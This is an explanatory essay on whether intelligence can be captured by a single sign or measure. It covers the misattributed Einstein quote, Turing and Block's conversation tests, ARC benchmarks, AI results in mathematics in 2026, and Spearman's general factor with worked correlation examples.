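# Can Intelligence Be Captured by a Single Measure or Sign? The Interdependence of Cognitive Abilities in People and Machines

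## What does it mean to call one thing the sign or measure of intelligence?

Intelligence usually means whatever lets a person, an animal, or perhaps now a computer program learn, reason and solve unfamiliar problems. Psychologists have tried to measure it for more than a century, mostly with tests that produce a single number, and AI companies now publish test scores for their products. For even longer, people have picked out one trait as the real mark of a good mind. A popular example is the sentence "The true sign of intelligence is not knowledge but imagination", which many websites credit to Albert Einstein.

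### What Einstein said

There is no good evidence that Einstein said the "true sign" sentence. Google Arts & Culture's *8 Albert Einstein Quotes* is typical in putting it under his name without citing a letter, speech or date. That list is unreliable, since it also credits him with "The only source of knowledge is experience", which Barbara Wolff of the Albert Einstein Archives does not count among his identifiable quotations, according to the Wikiquote page *Albert Einstein*. Wikiquote's volunteer editors had not debunked the "true sign" sentence as of February 2023, when it was on neither their long list of disputed Einstein sayings nor their list of misattributed ones. The disputed list did include "The measure of intelligence is the ability to change", which gives a different answer to the same question. The University of Pittsburgh's *A Warm-Up Exercise* (2024) has students sort such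 sayings into YES, NO and MAYBE, and by its standard the "true sign" sentence is at best a MAYBE, meaning that Einstein may have said it but nobody can find a definite source.

Einstein did say something close enough to explain the confusion. George Sylvester Viereck interviewed him for The Saturday Evening Post, which published the interview on 26 October 1929. Today in Science History's *Imagination is more important than knowledge* reprints the exchange. Viereck asked whether Einstein credited his discoveries to intuition or inspiration. Einstein answered that he sometimes felt he was right without knowing that he was, and that he had not been surprised when the eclipse of 1919 confirmed his theory of relativity. "Then you trust more to your imagination than to your knowledge?" asked Viereck. Einstein said he was enough of an artist to draw freely on his imagination, and added: "Imagination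 is more important than knowledge. Knowledge is limited. Imagination encircles the world."

Einstein was describing how he came to trust a hypothesis before the evidence was in. His answer doesn't address intelligence or how to recognise it in someone else. The Saturday Evening Post's *Albert Einstein* (2010), which returns to the interview, adds that the discovery also rested on his vast knowledge of physical science.

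The remark soon grew longer. In the version printed in *Cosmic Religion*, a 1931 collection of Einstein's opinions, imagination stimulates progress and gives birth to evolution. Today in Science History notes that the book cites no source for it. The Library of Congress' *Einstein's Folklore* (2013) traces a similar change in a related saying. In January 1958, Elizabeth Margulis told readers of a New Mexico library bulletin a story she had heard in Denver. A mother had asked Einstein what her child should read to become a scientist, and he had recommended fairy tales and more fairy tales, because a scientist needs creative imagination. The version now on the internet says that fairy tales will make children intelligent and that more of them will make children more intelligent, so advice about one career has become a general claim about intelligence. The "true sign" sentence seems to have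 developed from the 1929 interview in the same way, though the intermediate steps are missing.

### Sign, scale and cause

Sayings of this sort combine three claims that need different evidence. A sign claim is that some behaviour shows its producer to be intelligent. A scale claim is that one number can rank everybody. A cause claim is that one thing in the mind produces all intelligent behaviour. All three appear in the folklore. Imagination is called the "true sign" of intelligence. More fairy tales are said to make a child more intelligent, which treats intelligence as a quantity that can be increased. In a parallel legend that the Library of Congress found, the French mathematician Hermite urges the French Academy to develop the imagination of the young because "Everything comes from that."

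Signs also vary in strength. A behaviour is evidence of intelligence to the extent that intelligent beings produce it more often than others do. If nine in ten intelligent applicants solve a puzzle and three in ten of the rest do, then solving it triples the odds that an applicant is intelligent. Solving it would be proof only if none of the rest could ever do so. Even then, failing it would not prove a lack of intelligence, since an intelligent applicant may fail on a bad morning. Calling something *the* true sign of intelligence also implies that anyone who lacks it lacks intelligence.

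Sport shows that a sign of an ability, a scale for ranking it and its cause can be three different things. In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, Walter Lippmann (1922) mocked intelligence testers by imagining a committee of sporting experts asked to devise a test, an hour long at most, of the true athletic capacity of all men for their whole careers. Such a committee could use a standing backflip as a sign, because anyone who can do one is athletic. But a backflip doesn't rank a marathon runner against a weightlifter if neither can do one, and it doesn't explain what makes people athletic. The decathlon provides a scale, because its ten events and points table put every competitor in order. However, a different points table would give a different order, no single event identifies an athlete, and no single organ produces the overall score. Muscle contraction is a cause of every athletic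 performance, but it also produces ordinary walking, so seeing it is little evidence that someone is athletic, and it doesn't rank the runner against the weightlifter.

### What the tests test

In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring famously wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this narrow definition as a starting point, to be kept only until observation allowed a broader one, and he wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word than "intelligence." He based the definition on how a large group performs on tests. People's scores vary, but they hardly change when the group retakes the same test, and a different test shows roughly the same differences between people.

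The correlation makes "roughly" exact by expressing how closely standing on one measure goes with standing on another, as a number between −1 and +1. It is computed by writing each person's two scores as distances from the average, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), multiplying the two distances, and averaging the products over everyone. At +1, each person's two distances are equal; at 0, a person's standing on one measure gives no straight-line prediction of standing on the other. The usual way to find the share of variation that two measures have in common is to square the correlation, so an ability that correlates 0.6 with intelligence shares 36 percent of its variation with it, which leaves 64 percent for everything else. Boring therefore overstated the share when he told his readers to think of such an ability as 60 percent intelligence and 40 percent something special.

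Most intelligence tests in Boring's day were already test batteries, sets of separate tests (of arithmetic or verbal relations, say) that together yield one total. When every test in a battery correlates positively with every other, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. The general factor, or *g*, is a statistical summary of what the tests in a battery have in common. Boring called it the "common factor." His readers tended to miss his conclusion that there can be no test of pure intelligence, since the factor appears only through some special ability.

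Boring then came close to naming a cause. He suggested that intelligence is like power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and that a special ability is like a machine that uses the power. The correlations don't require this explanation. Scores might have something in common because of one source of power, or because of several causes that tend to occur together. A scale can work reasonably well even when nobody knows what causes the differences it measures, and elsewhere in the same essay Boring was more careful about this. He reported that children keep roughly their rank from about the age of five, but left open whether heredity, the womb or infancy had settled it.

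The obvious drawback of defining intelligence by the tests is that changing the tests changes the intelligence. Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery of the "A" Men*, had made the related point a year earlier that people mistake the test for something like a foot rule because its results are numbers. The same ruler can measure a row of soldiers and a heap of bricks because length is the same quality in both. An intelligence test can't be assumed to carry over from one kind of subject to another in this way. Boring would probably have agreed, at least about animals. He wrote that a rat in a maze displays a special ability, and that the maze is not a test of intelligence until correlations show that it is. The same caution applies when someone gives a computer program an examination written for people. The program does earn its score, but the correlations that gave such scores their meaning came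 from human beings.

### Some seventy definitions

Few people have been satisfied with Boring's answer. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 71 definitions, 18 from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Five mention imagination in some form, and about eight make knowledge, or acquiring it, part of intelligence. Only one, from the AllWords dictionary, mentions both. None of the AI researchers mentions imagination, and two describe intelligence as what a system needs when its knowledge is incomplete.

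Some definitions of intelligence differ only in wording, as Legg and Hutter point out, but others directly contradict each other. Arthur Jensen saw intelligence as a general factor running through all types of performance, while Anne Anastasi saw it as a composite of the several functions a particular culture happens to require, rather than a single ability. Some definitions also answer different questions. Alfred Binet, who devised the first practical intelligence test, called judgement the "fundamental faculty", which is close to a claim about what causes intelligence. Marvin Minsky's definition, "the ability to solve hard problems", doesn't specify a cause and encourages people to look for signs.

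Legg and Hutter's own proposal is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", an agent being anything that acts. They reached it by pulling out what the other definitions shared: an agent dealing with its surroundings, success at some goal, and adaptability when goals and surroundings change. They grant that no definition is objectively the correct one. Theirs is a pure scale claim, with no view about what goes on inside the agent, and that makes it convenient for comparing people with machines. The difficulty is the decathlon's. Someone has to decide which environments count and for how much, and a different decision may put two agents in a different order. (Their formal version adds up expected reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight.)

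Researchers are still proposing new definitions of intelligence. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) treats intelligence as a way of generating new items from given ones. It derives Legg and Hutter's definition as the case in which an agent generates behaviour and that behaviour is scored by the reward it earns from the environment.

No definition of intelligence is generally accepted, so it is more useful to define the narrower terms. Knowledge is the facts, vocabulary and skills someone has learned. Imagination is the ability to represent what is not present or not actual, including hypotheses and plans, with or without mental images. In the same 1929 interview, Einstein said that nobody can visualise four dimensions except mathematically, and that he thought in four dimensions "only abstractly". A definition that required mental images would exclude much of what he meant by imagination.

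A language model is a program that, given some text, estimates how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, and it can write by choosing one piece after another. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next piece across an enormous quantity of text, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes next, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rewards some of the attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers and outside testers score AI systems. A collection of benchmarks resembles a test battery taken by models instead of people, and anyone can compute correlations across models the same way, though these may not mean the same thing as correlations across people.

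### Three ways for abilities to depend on each other

Knowledge and imagination may depend on each other, though the Einstein saying contrasts them as if a mind had to be strong in one or the other. "Depend" has several meanings here.

Two abilities may simply correlate, meaning that people in a population who have more of one tend to have more of the other. This can happen even if neither ability improves the other. For example, spelling and arithmetic could correlate in a school only because the same children missed lessons through illness.

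Abilities can also help each other grow. Children learn words by reading, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, so they read more. This happens within one person over years, so researchers have to follow the same children to observe it, or teach one skill and measure the effect on the other. Such growth often leaves the two abilities correlated, but researchers who test people only once can't distinguish this correlation from the one that illness produced.

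Some tasks need both abilities at once. Boring's power and machine are an example, since neither does anything visible without the other. He thought it pointless to ask which mattered more. A better example comes from Einstein's 1922 lecture at Kyoto, quoted on the Wikiquote page *Albert Einstein*. He was sitting in the patent office at Bern in 1907 when he suddenly thought that a person in free fall would not feel his own weight, and this led him toward a theory of gravitation. Anyone can imagine a falling man, but to develop a theory from that thought, Einstein also had to know a good deal about how bodies fall and what existing physics left unexplained.

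Correlations can completely miss this last kind of dependence. Suppose, as a simplification, that a physicist's success equals knowledge multiplied by imagination. Both are indispensable, because if either is zero there is no success. If we test only professional physicists, and they all know about the same amount of physics, the differences in their success will depend on imagination alone. Knowledge will seem not to matter, because it hardly varies. A physicist who had worked only with such colleagues might sincerely say that imagination is more important than knowledge. He would be right about them, but a first-year student who skipped learning physics on his advice would have no success.

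## Has any single behaviour proved to be a decisive sign of intelligence?

No single behaviour has proved to be a decisive sign of intelligence. Philosophers and engineers have proposed several since the seventeenth century, and machines now produce most of them. Each time a machine succeeded, people could conclude either that it was intelligent or that the sign was weaker than it had looked. They have usually chosen the second conclusion, often correctly.

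### Descartes's speech test and action test

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes offered two tests that he considered certain for telling a well-made mechanical human from a real one, though he thought nobody could tell a mechanical monkey from a real monkey. The first test was speech. A machine might utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it in the right place, but it could not rearrange its words to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. The second was action. A machine might do some things better than any human, but it would fail at others. Descartes called reason a universal instrument that works in any situation, whereas a machine would need a special arrangement of parts for each kind of action. He thought it practically impossible to fit enough arrangements into one machine to cover all the situations of life.

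This argument about counting was a good one against clockwork, but it fails against computers because one computer can run any program, and one program can learn to do many things. Chatbots now respond sensibly to almost anything people type, so the speech test no longer separates humans from machines. The action test has held up better because it requires a broad range of abilities, and people still argue about how broad the abilities of AI systems are.

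Descartes used both tests only to rule out reason: failure was supposed to expose a machine. A machine that passes refutes his claim that no machine could, but concluding that whatever passes must have reason requires a further argument.

### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing made a version of that further argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and has to say which is which. If interrogators can't tell them apart, Turing thought, they have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. He conceded that a machine might think in an unhuman way and lose the game, so losing would prove little. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing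 correctly after five minutes.

Machines met the prediction late, but eventually exceeded it by a wide margin. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online workers from the platform Prolific. Each interrogator chatted with a human and an AI system at the same time on a split screen for five minutes, then judged which was human. The AI systems were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Two of the models played some games with only an instruction to seem human and others with a detailed persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, writes very short replies and doesn't know much about the world. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators took the AI for the human, over 1,023 games. Guessing would give 50 percent.

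| AI system | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did. Interrogators were not simply guessing, since they beat ELIZA easily.

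The other rows make the test doubtful as a sign of intelligence. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, but a page of instructions about slang and punctuation is very unlikely to have doubled its intelligence. Jones and Bergen reply that adapting easily to instructions is part of a model's ability. That is fair, but GPT-4.5 had this ability with or without the persona, and it passed only with it. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although ELIZA can't write a paragraph or solve an equation. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI.

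The interrogators mostly weren't looking for intelligence. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. One of the more reliable reasons for calling a witness human was that the witness didn't know something. To win, a machine therefore has to hide some of its knowledge. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness. In their view, intelligence may have looked like the main obstacle to seeming human in 1950, but it is now only one of several.

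### Block's lookup table

A longer game with expert interrogators would remove some of these problems. But the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that lengthening the game could never remove all of them.

1. A conversation test has a time limit, say an hour, and people type at a limited speed. The number of possible typed conversations is therefore finite, though enormous.
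2. Some of these are conversations in which one party's replies are all sensible. In principle, a very large and patient team of programmers could write out every one of them.
3. A machine stores the list. When the interrogator types an opening message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the reply that comes next. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all three messages, and so on until the hour is up.
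4. The machine gives sensible replies to everything, so it passes any conversation test of that length, whoever the interrogator is.
5. But it only looks things up. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.
6. So a system can have every capacity for intelligent conversation that the test could detect and still not be intelligent. Whether it is intelligent depends partly on how it produces the replies.

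If any step is open to objection, it is the fifth. Someone could insist that the whole apparatus is intelligent in an odd way. But most people find it hard to call a machine intelligent when it never works anything out, and Block needs only one counterexample.

Daniel Dennett answered in *Can Machines Think?* (1985) that nobody could build the table. Even if the interrogator had only a thousand sensible things to type at each turn, which is far too few, the table would need a thousand entries for the first turn, a million for two turns, and 10^81 for 27 turns, which is more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Anything that can sustain a long, open conversation must therefore produce its replies in some more economical way, and Dennett thought that the only economical ways would involve a great deal of real understanding. A short test is enough because the interrogator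 might ask about anything, so the machine must be ready for all of it.

Descartes thought a machine would need a part for every situation, and so could never pass the test. Dennett replies with the same counting argument, but takes it to show that a machine that did pass couldn't be made of such parts.

Block and Dennett can both be right. Block shows that intelligence is not the same thing as a capacity to behave in certain ways, but such behaviour can still be excellent evidence of intelligence in practice, as Dennett argues. However, Dennett's reply depends on the test being long and open. In the 2025 experiment the median game had eight messages, perhaps four of them from the interrogator. At a thousand options per turn, four turns need a table of only 10^12 entries, which a large data centre could hold. A realistic number of options would make the table impossibly large again, but it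 could be smaller if interrogators all asked about predictable topics such as the weather. A fixed examination with published questions is much more vulnerable, since a table of the answers fits on a sheet of paper. AI researchers face a small version of Block's machine when a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training.

Dennett knew that people could cheat a quick test. He jokingly proposed that a great city is one where, on any given day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. It's a good test, but it would stop working if the Chamber of Commerce of Great Falls, Montana, hired some musicians, ten basketball players and a chef, and rented a cheap Rembrandt. Dennett assumed that nobody would bother, but companies do go to that kind of trouble to pass intelligence tests for machines, because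 large sums of money depend on the results.

### Chess and coloured grids

Chess was the first sign to fail publicly in this way. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat every human would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined up to about 200 million positions a second but could not hold a conversation on any subject.

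Hofstadter's guess was reasonable on the evidence he had. Every strong chess player he could have met was a person who could also hold a conversation. Deep Blue showed that a fast search with a well-tuned scoring rule could produce the same moves without a person's other abilities, something nobody could have learned by studying grandmasters.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can build the solution into the program or give it unlimited practice. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. For example, two students who both score 80 on a Spanish test are not equally good at learning languages if one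 studied for a month and the other grew up in Madrid.

His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each puzzle has a different rule, so practice should help less than it does in chess.

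The results depend heavily on the version and the date.

- ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, resisted language models for about five years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent within the test's spending limit and 87.5 percent with far more computing. OpenAI had trained it on most of the public practice puzzles.
- ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 percent of the private set, as Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes. Competition entries run on very limited hardware, and large commercial models soon did much better: Google reported 84.6 percent for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026.
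- ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the goal is. Human testers could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1 percent when the test came out.

Chollet proposed that general intelligence will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He did not treat a pass on ARC-AGI-1 as proof of it. His standard requires an open-ended series of tests, so no single result can be decisive.

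It is also unclear what a high ARC score indicates. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared ARC scores with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and with practical tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. Models that did better on ARC were not reliably better on the other measures. They conclude that evaluators should measure how widely and dependably a system performs rather than try to detect intelligence behind the performance. The comparison is evidence against ARC as a guide to usefulness, but weaker evidence against it as a sign of learning efficiency, since people may vote for an answer because it is friendly or well laid out.

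### Why a sign can fail when machines take the test

All these signs worked well enough among people. What went wrong has a simple arithmetic, which extends the earlier example of the puzzle that triples the odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of general reasoners ÷ pass rate of everyone else)

Even a strong sign of general reasoning can be inconclusive. Suppose that 90 percent of general reasoners pass a test and 10 percent of others do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a candidate is a general reasoner by nine. If the chance was 50 percent before the test, it rises to 90 percent, but if it was 10 percent, it rises only to 50 percent.

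If developers now train their systems for the test, using thousands of similar questions and rewarding each correct answer, general reasoners might pass 99 percent of the time and all other systems 97 percent. A pass would then multiply the odds that a system is a general reasoner by only 1.02, raising an even chance to 50.5 percent. The questions and marks would be the same, but a pass would provide almost no evidence of general reasoning. A failure would still be useful evidence, since it would be three times as common among the other systems, but few systems would fail. The same problem can arise with any number that people have reason to push up.

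The sign can also fail when nobody has trained for the test, because the 10 percent was a figure for human beings. People have small memories, limited time and roughly similar brains, so the easiest way for them to pass a hard reasoning test is usually to reason. A model that has been trained on most of the published text in a subject can also pass easily by recalling that text. Goldberg (2026) makes this point about her own field in *Mathematics and AI*, noting that models have taken in the entire corpus of past mathematics, which no human mathematician can do. An examiner who applies the 10 percent to models is using a figure that nobody has measured for them.

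Measuring how reliably a test identifies general reasoners would require many AI systems already known to be general reasoners and many known not to be, and anyone who could sort them that confidently would have little need for the test.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematical discovery is the strongest challenge to the view that no single behaviour is a decisive sign of intelligence. Nobody can look up the proof of an open problem, and a computer can check one, so a solver can't succeed by fooling a human judge.

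*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) reports that by early August 2026 OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had not necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime. He observed that the most famous successes so far were nearly all counterexamples, and he correctly expected his account to go out of date quickly. On 8 September OpenAI answered the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof rather than a counterexample. He said that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers.

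Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day and found every step valid. No version for human readers exists. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

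Between the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that language models can solve major open problems. They wrote that solving a famous problem "has been a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods", but is only a tool and proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

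In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) give the best explanation of why producing a proof was once a decisive sign of intelligence and no longer is. They distinguish a proof in the logical sense, which is a chain of steps that a machine can check, from a proof in the intelligible sense, which gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp and use elsewhere. No human could produce an enormously complicated chain of steps without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. With AI, a proof can be logical without being intelligible. In terms of the previous section's arithmetic, the pass rate of those without shareable insight used to be close to zero, and it need not be now.

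The critics could be accused of changing their standard, since mathematicians spent decades admiring whoever solved the great problems and the problems were called a proxy only once machines solved them. Two replies to the declaration, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), come close to making this accusation. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind wrote that the medallists' objections "will not age well", and that if celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, that is itself a discovery. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that mathematics is about understanding, but found it strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it so efficiently.

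Mathematicians had stated the supposedly new standard before the machines succeeded, so the medallists didn't invent it in September 2026. In 1994, William Thurston remarked, "What we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving the Navier–Stokes problem, explains that it wants a proof because a proof gives understanding as well as certainty.

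But understanding was never every mathematician's goal. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand. He had described the same spectrum a quarter of a century earlier, and he didn't want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues that their temperament was wrong. Goldberg admits that mathematicians had not clearly worked out their fundamental purpose until AI forced them to. The complaint is therefore about half right. The goal is old, but hiring committees and prize juries measured progress toward it by counting solved problems, and few of them objected while only humans were solving them.

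The medallists' claim also needs a test, but it was a claim about what is good for mathematics. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, defends the same view on practical grounds, arguing that people who lack understanding can't even work out which questions to ask. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, apply it to the November result, which has given humans an answer but, so far, almost no insight. All of this may be true and still tell us very little about whether Claude is intelligent. Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with formulas that took other mathematicians decades to prove, and nobody thought him less gifted because his readers were confused. A proof that humans can't follow contributes little to human understanding, but it can still be strong evidence about the ability of whatever found it.

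The proof can't have come from a table like Block's, because nobody had it to put in. It doesn't by itself separate Claude's contribution from Alpöge's, but Goldberg reports that models had already solved real research problems from a single prompt, including some that she had tried and failed to solve herself. The proof also doesn't rule out Deep Blue's kind of narrowness, which is great power in a subject where a computer can check every attempt. That objection is weaker here than it was for chess, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Goldberg's models take a request in ordinary English, build a Lean certificate and write up the paper.

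Some critics did name in advance what they were waiting for. In August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* described the results of the time as fairly low-hanging fruit, and set a higher bar: an AI that develops a substantial new conceptual framework in order to solve a problem. This is a fair way to raise a standard, because it gives a reason and tells the other side what would count as success. Unfortunately the Riemann proof is hard to mark against it. There may be a new framework somewhere in the 17 million lines, and someone would have to understand them to find it. (Whether AI systems can invent new methods in AI research is a separate question, with tests of its own.)

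### How much a sign can count for

A single behaviour can be strong evidence of intelligence without being decisive. The evidence is strongest when the task is new, the system's developers had not prepared for it, and nobody can think of a shortcut to success. A proof of a famous open problem meets the first and third conditions well, whereas five minutes of small talk meets none of them well.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about how to define intelligence. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones applied several published definitions to the claim that current systems already have artificial general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on performance, but not under definitions based on a full psychological profile or on Chollet's notion of learning efficiency. More test results could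 not have made these definitions agree, because they use different criteria.

Several signs are better than one, but how much better depends on how they are related. Suppose passing any one of three tests multiplies the odds that a system can reason generally by nine. If the results are linked only through general reasoning, passing all three multiplies the odds by 729. But if the same large store of memorised text is enough to pass all three, a system that passes one will pass the rest anyway, and three passes still multiply the odds by only nine. Anyone combining signs of intelligence therefore has to know why success on one task goes with success on another.

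## Is there one general ability or several?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on almost every other. Psychologists have known this since 1904 but have disagreed about how to explain it. Some concluded that all intellectual work draws on a single general ability, others that intelligence consists of several abilities that happen to go together. Most researchers now accept a compromise, a hierarchy with a general factor above several broad abilities. This hierarchy describes test scores well, but the scores alone can't show whether anything in the mind corresponds to the general factor.

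### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Charles Spearman thought his predecessors were wrong to define mental faculties before looking for them. He instead took everything that could plausibly be called intelligence and calculated which measures correlated. He used examination results, the same results adjusted for age, and teachers' opinions of who was bright. To grade common sense in one village, he interviewed the oldest child at the school about all the others, and had the second oldest come in as she left so that their judgments would be independent. He then tested how finely the children could distinguish pitches, shades and weights.

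Spearman tested only 123 people in all, and his best-known table comes from a preparatory school with 33 boys. Every correlation in the table is positive. The highest is 0.83, between classics and French, and the lowest is 0.40, between musical talent and pitch discrimination. Musical talent correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with pitch discrimination, the opposite of what we would expect if these were separate abilities.

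Spearman concluded that every kind of intellectual work draws on "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that whatever else each kind requires is specific to it. Much of the later argument about the general factor has been about whether it is one function or a group of them.

He also made a bolder claim, that general intelligence and general sensory discrimination are the same thing. In the village the two correlated by only 0.38 on average. But both measures were unreliable, since two gradings of the children's intelligence agreed with each other by 0.55 and the gradings of their senses agreed by 0.25. Spearman had devised a correction for this, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

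0.38 ÷ √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1.02

A real correlation can't exceed 1, so he took the answer to be 1. With so few children and such noisy tests, the correction was probably magnifying chance error as well as the real correlation. Similar corrections, discussed below, make a large difference to what intelligence tests seem to predict.

### The one-factor model

Spearman's idea is easy to write down. Measure every score in standard deviations from the average. Then, for each test,

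score = loading × *g* + specific part

A test's loading is its correlation with the general factor, *g*. Its specific part covers any skill that only that test requires, plus luck. The model assumes that the specific parts of different tests are unrelated to each other and to *g*. The correlation between two tests is the product of each person's two standardized scores, averaged over everyone. The terms that contain a specific part average to zero, which leaves the product of the two loadings.

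Suppose an arithmetic test loads 0.8 on *g*, a vocabulary test 0.7 and a puzzle test 0.6. Arithmetic and vocabulary should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, arithmetic and puzzles at 0.48, and vocabulary and puzzles at 0.42. A researcher sees only the correlations and has to work back to the loadings. The loading of arithmetic, for example, is √(0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42) = 0.8.

The model fits Spearman's table very well. The best-fitting loadings are about 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music.

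| Pair | Observed correlation | Product of loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Classics and French | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| French and mathematics | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| French and pitch | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| English and mathematics | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Classics and music | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Mathematics and pitch | 0.45 | 0.50 |

No pair in the full table misses by more than 0.06, and with 33 boys chance alone could produce misses of that size.

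Checking the model takes four tests, because some set of three loadings will nearly always reproduce the positive correlations among three tests. If a fourth test has a loading of 0.5, it should correlate 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 with the other three. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the correlations within the two pairs gives 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42, which all equal 0.168. Spearman later used this equality to test whether one factor is enough.

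Larger batteries of tests usually don't fit a single common factor. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard battery, includes tests of vocabulary and general information, a task of copying patterns with coloured blocks, and a set of jigsaw puzzles. In one Scottish sample, vocabulary correlated 0.72 with information, and blocks correlated 0.58 with jigsaws. Both verbal tests correlated 0.45 with blocks and 0.32 with jigsaws. If one factor explained all these correlations, splitting the four tests into two pairs and multiplying the pairs' correlations would give about the same product for every split. Pairing the tests by kind gives 0.72 × 0.58 = 0.42, while either of the other pairings gives 0.45 × 0.32 = 0.14. The two verbal tests therefore share something beyond the general factor, and so do the two puzzles. All six correlations are positive, so the tests still share a general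 factor, but it can't be the only common factor.

Spearman knew about such exceptions as early as 1906 and explained them away by saying the tests involved weren't distinct. By 1927 he had reluctantly accepted group factors, which only some tests share.

### What "variance explained" means

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that *g* explains. For the three imaginary tests the shares are 64, 49 and 36 percent, so *g* explains about 50 percent of the variance in the battery. In real batteries the figure is usually 40 to 50 percent.

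The 45 percent figure is the share of the differences between people's scores that *g* explains, not the share of anyone's thinking that depends on it. If everyone in a sample had the same *g*, it would explain none of the differences between their scores, even if they all relied on it completely. The rest includes knacks for particular tests and measurement error as well as other kinds of intelligence.

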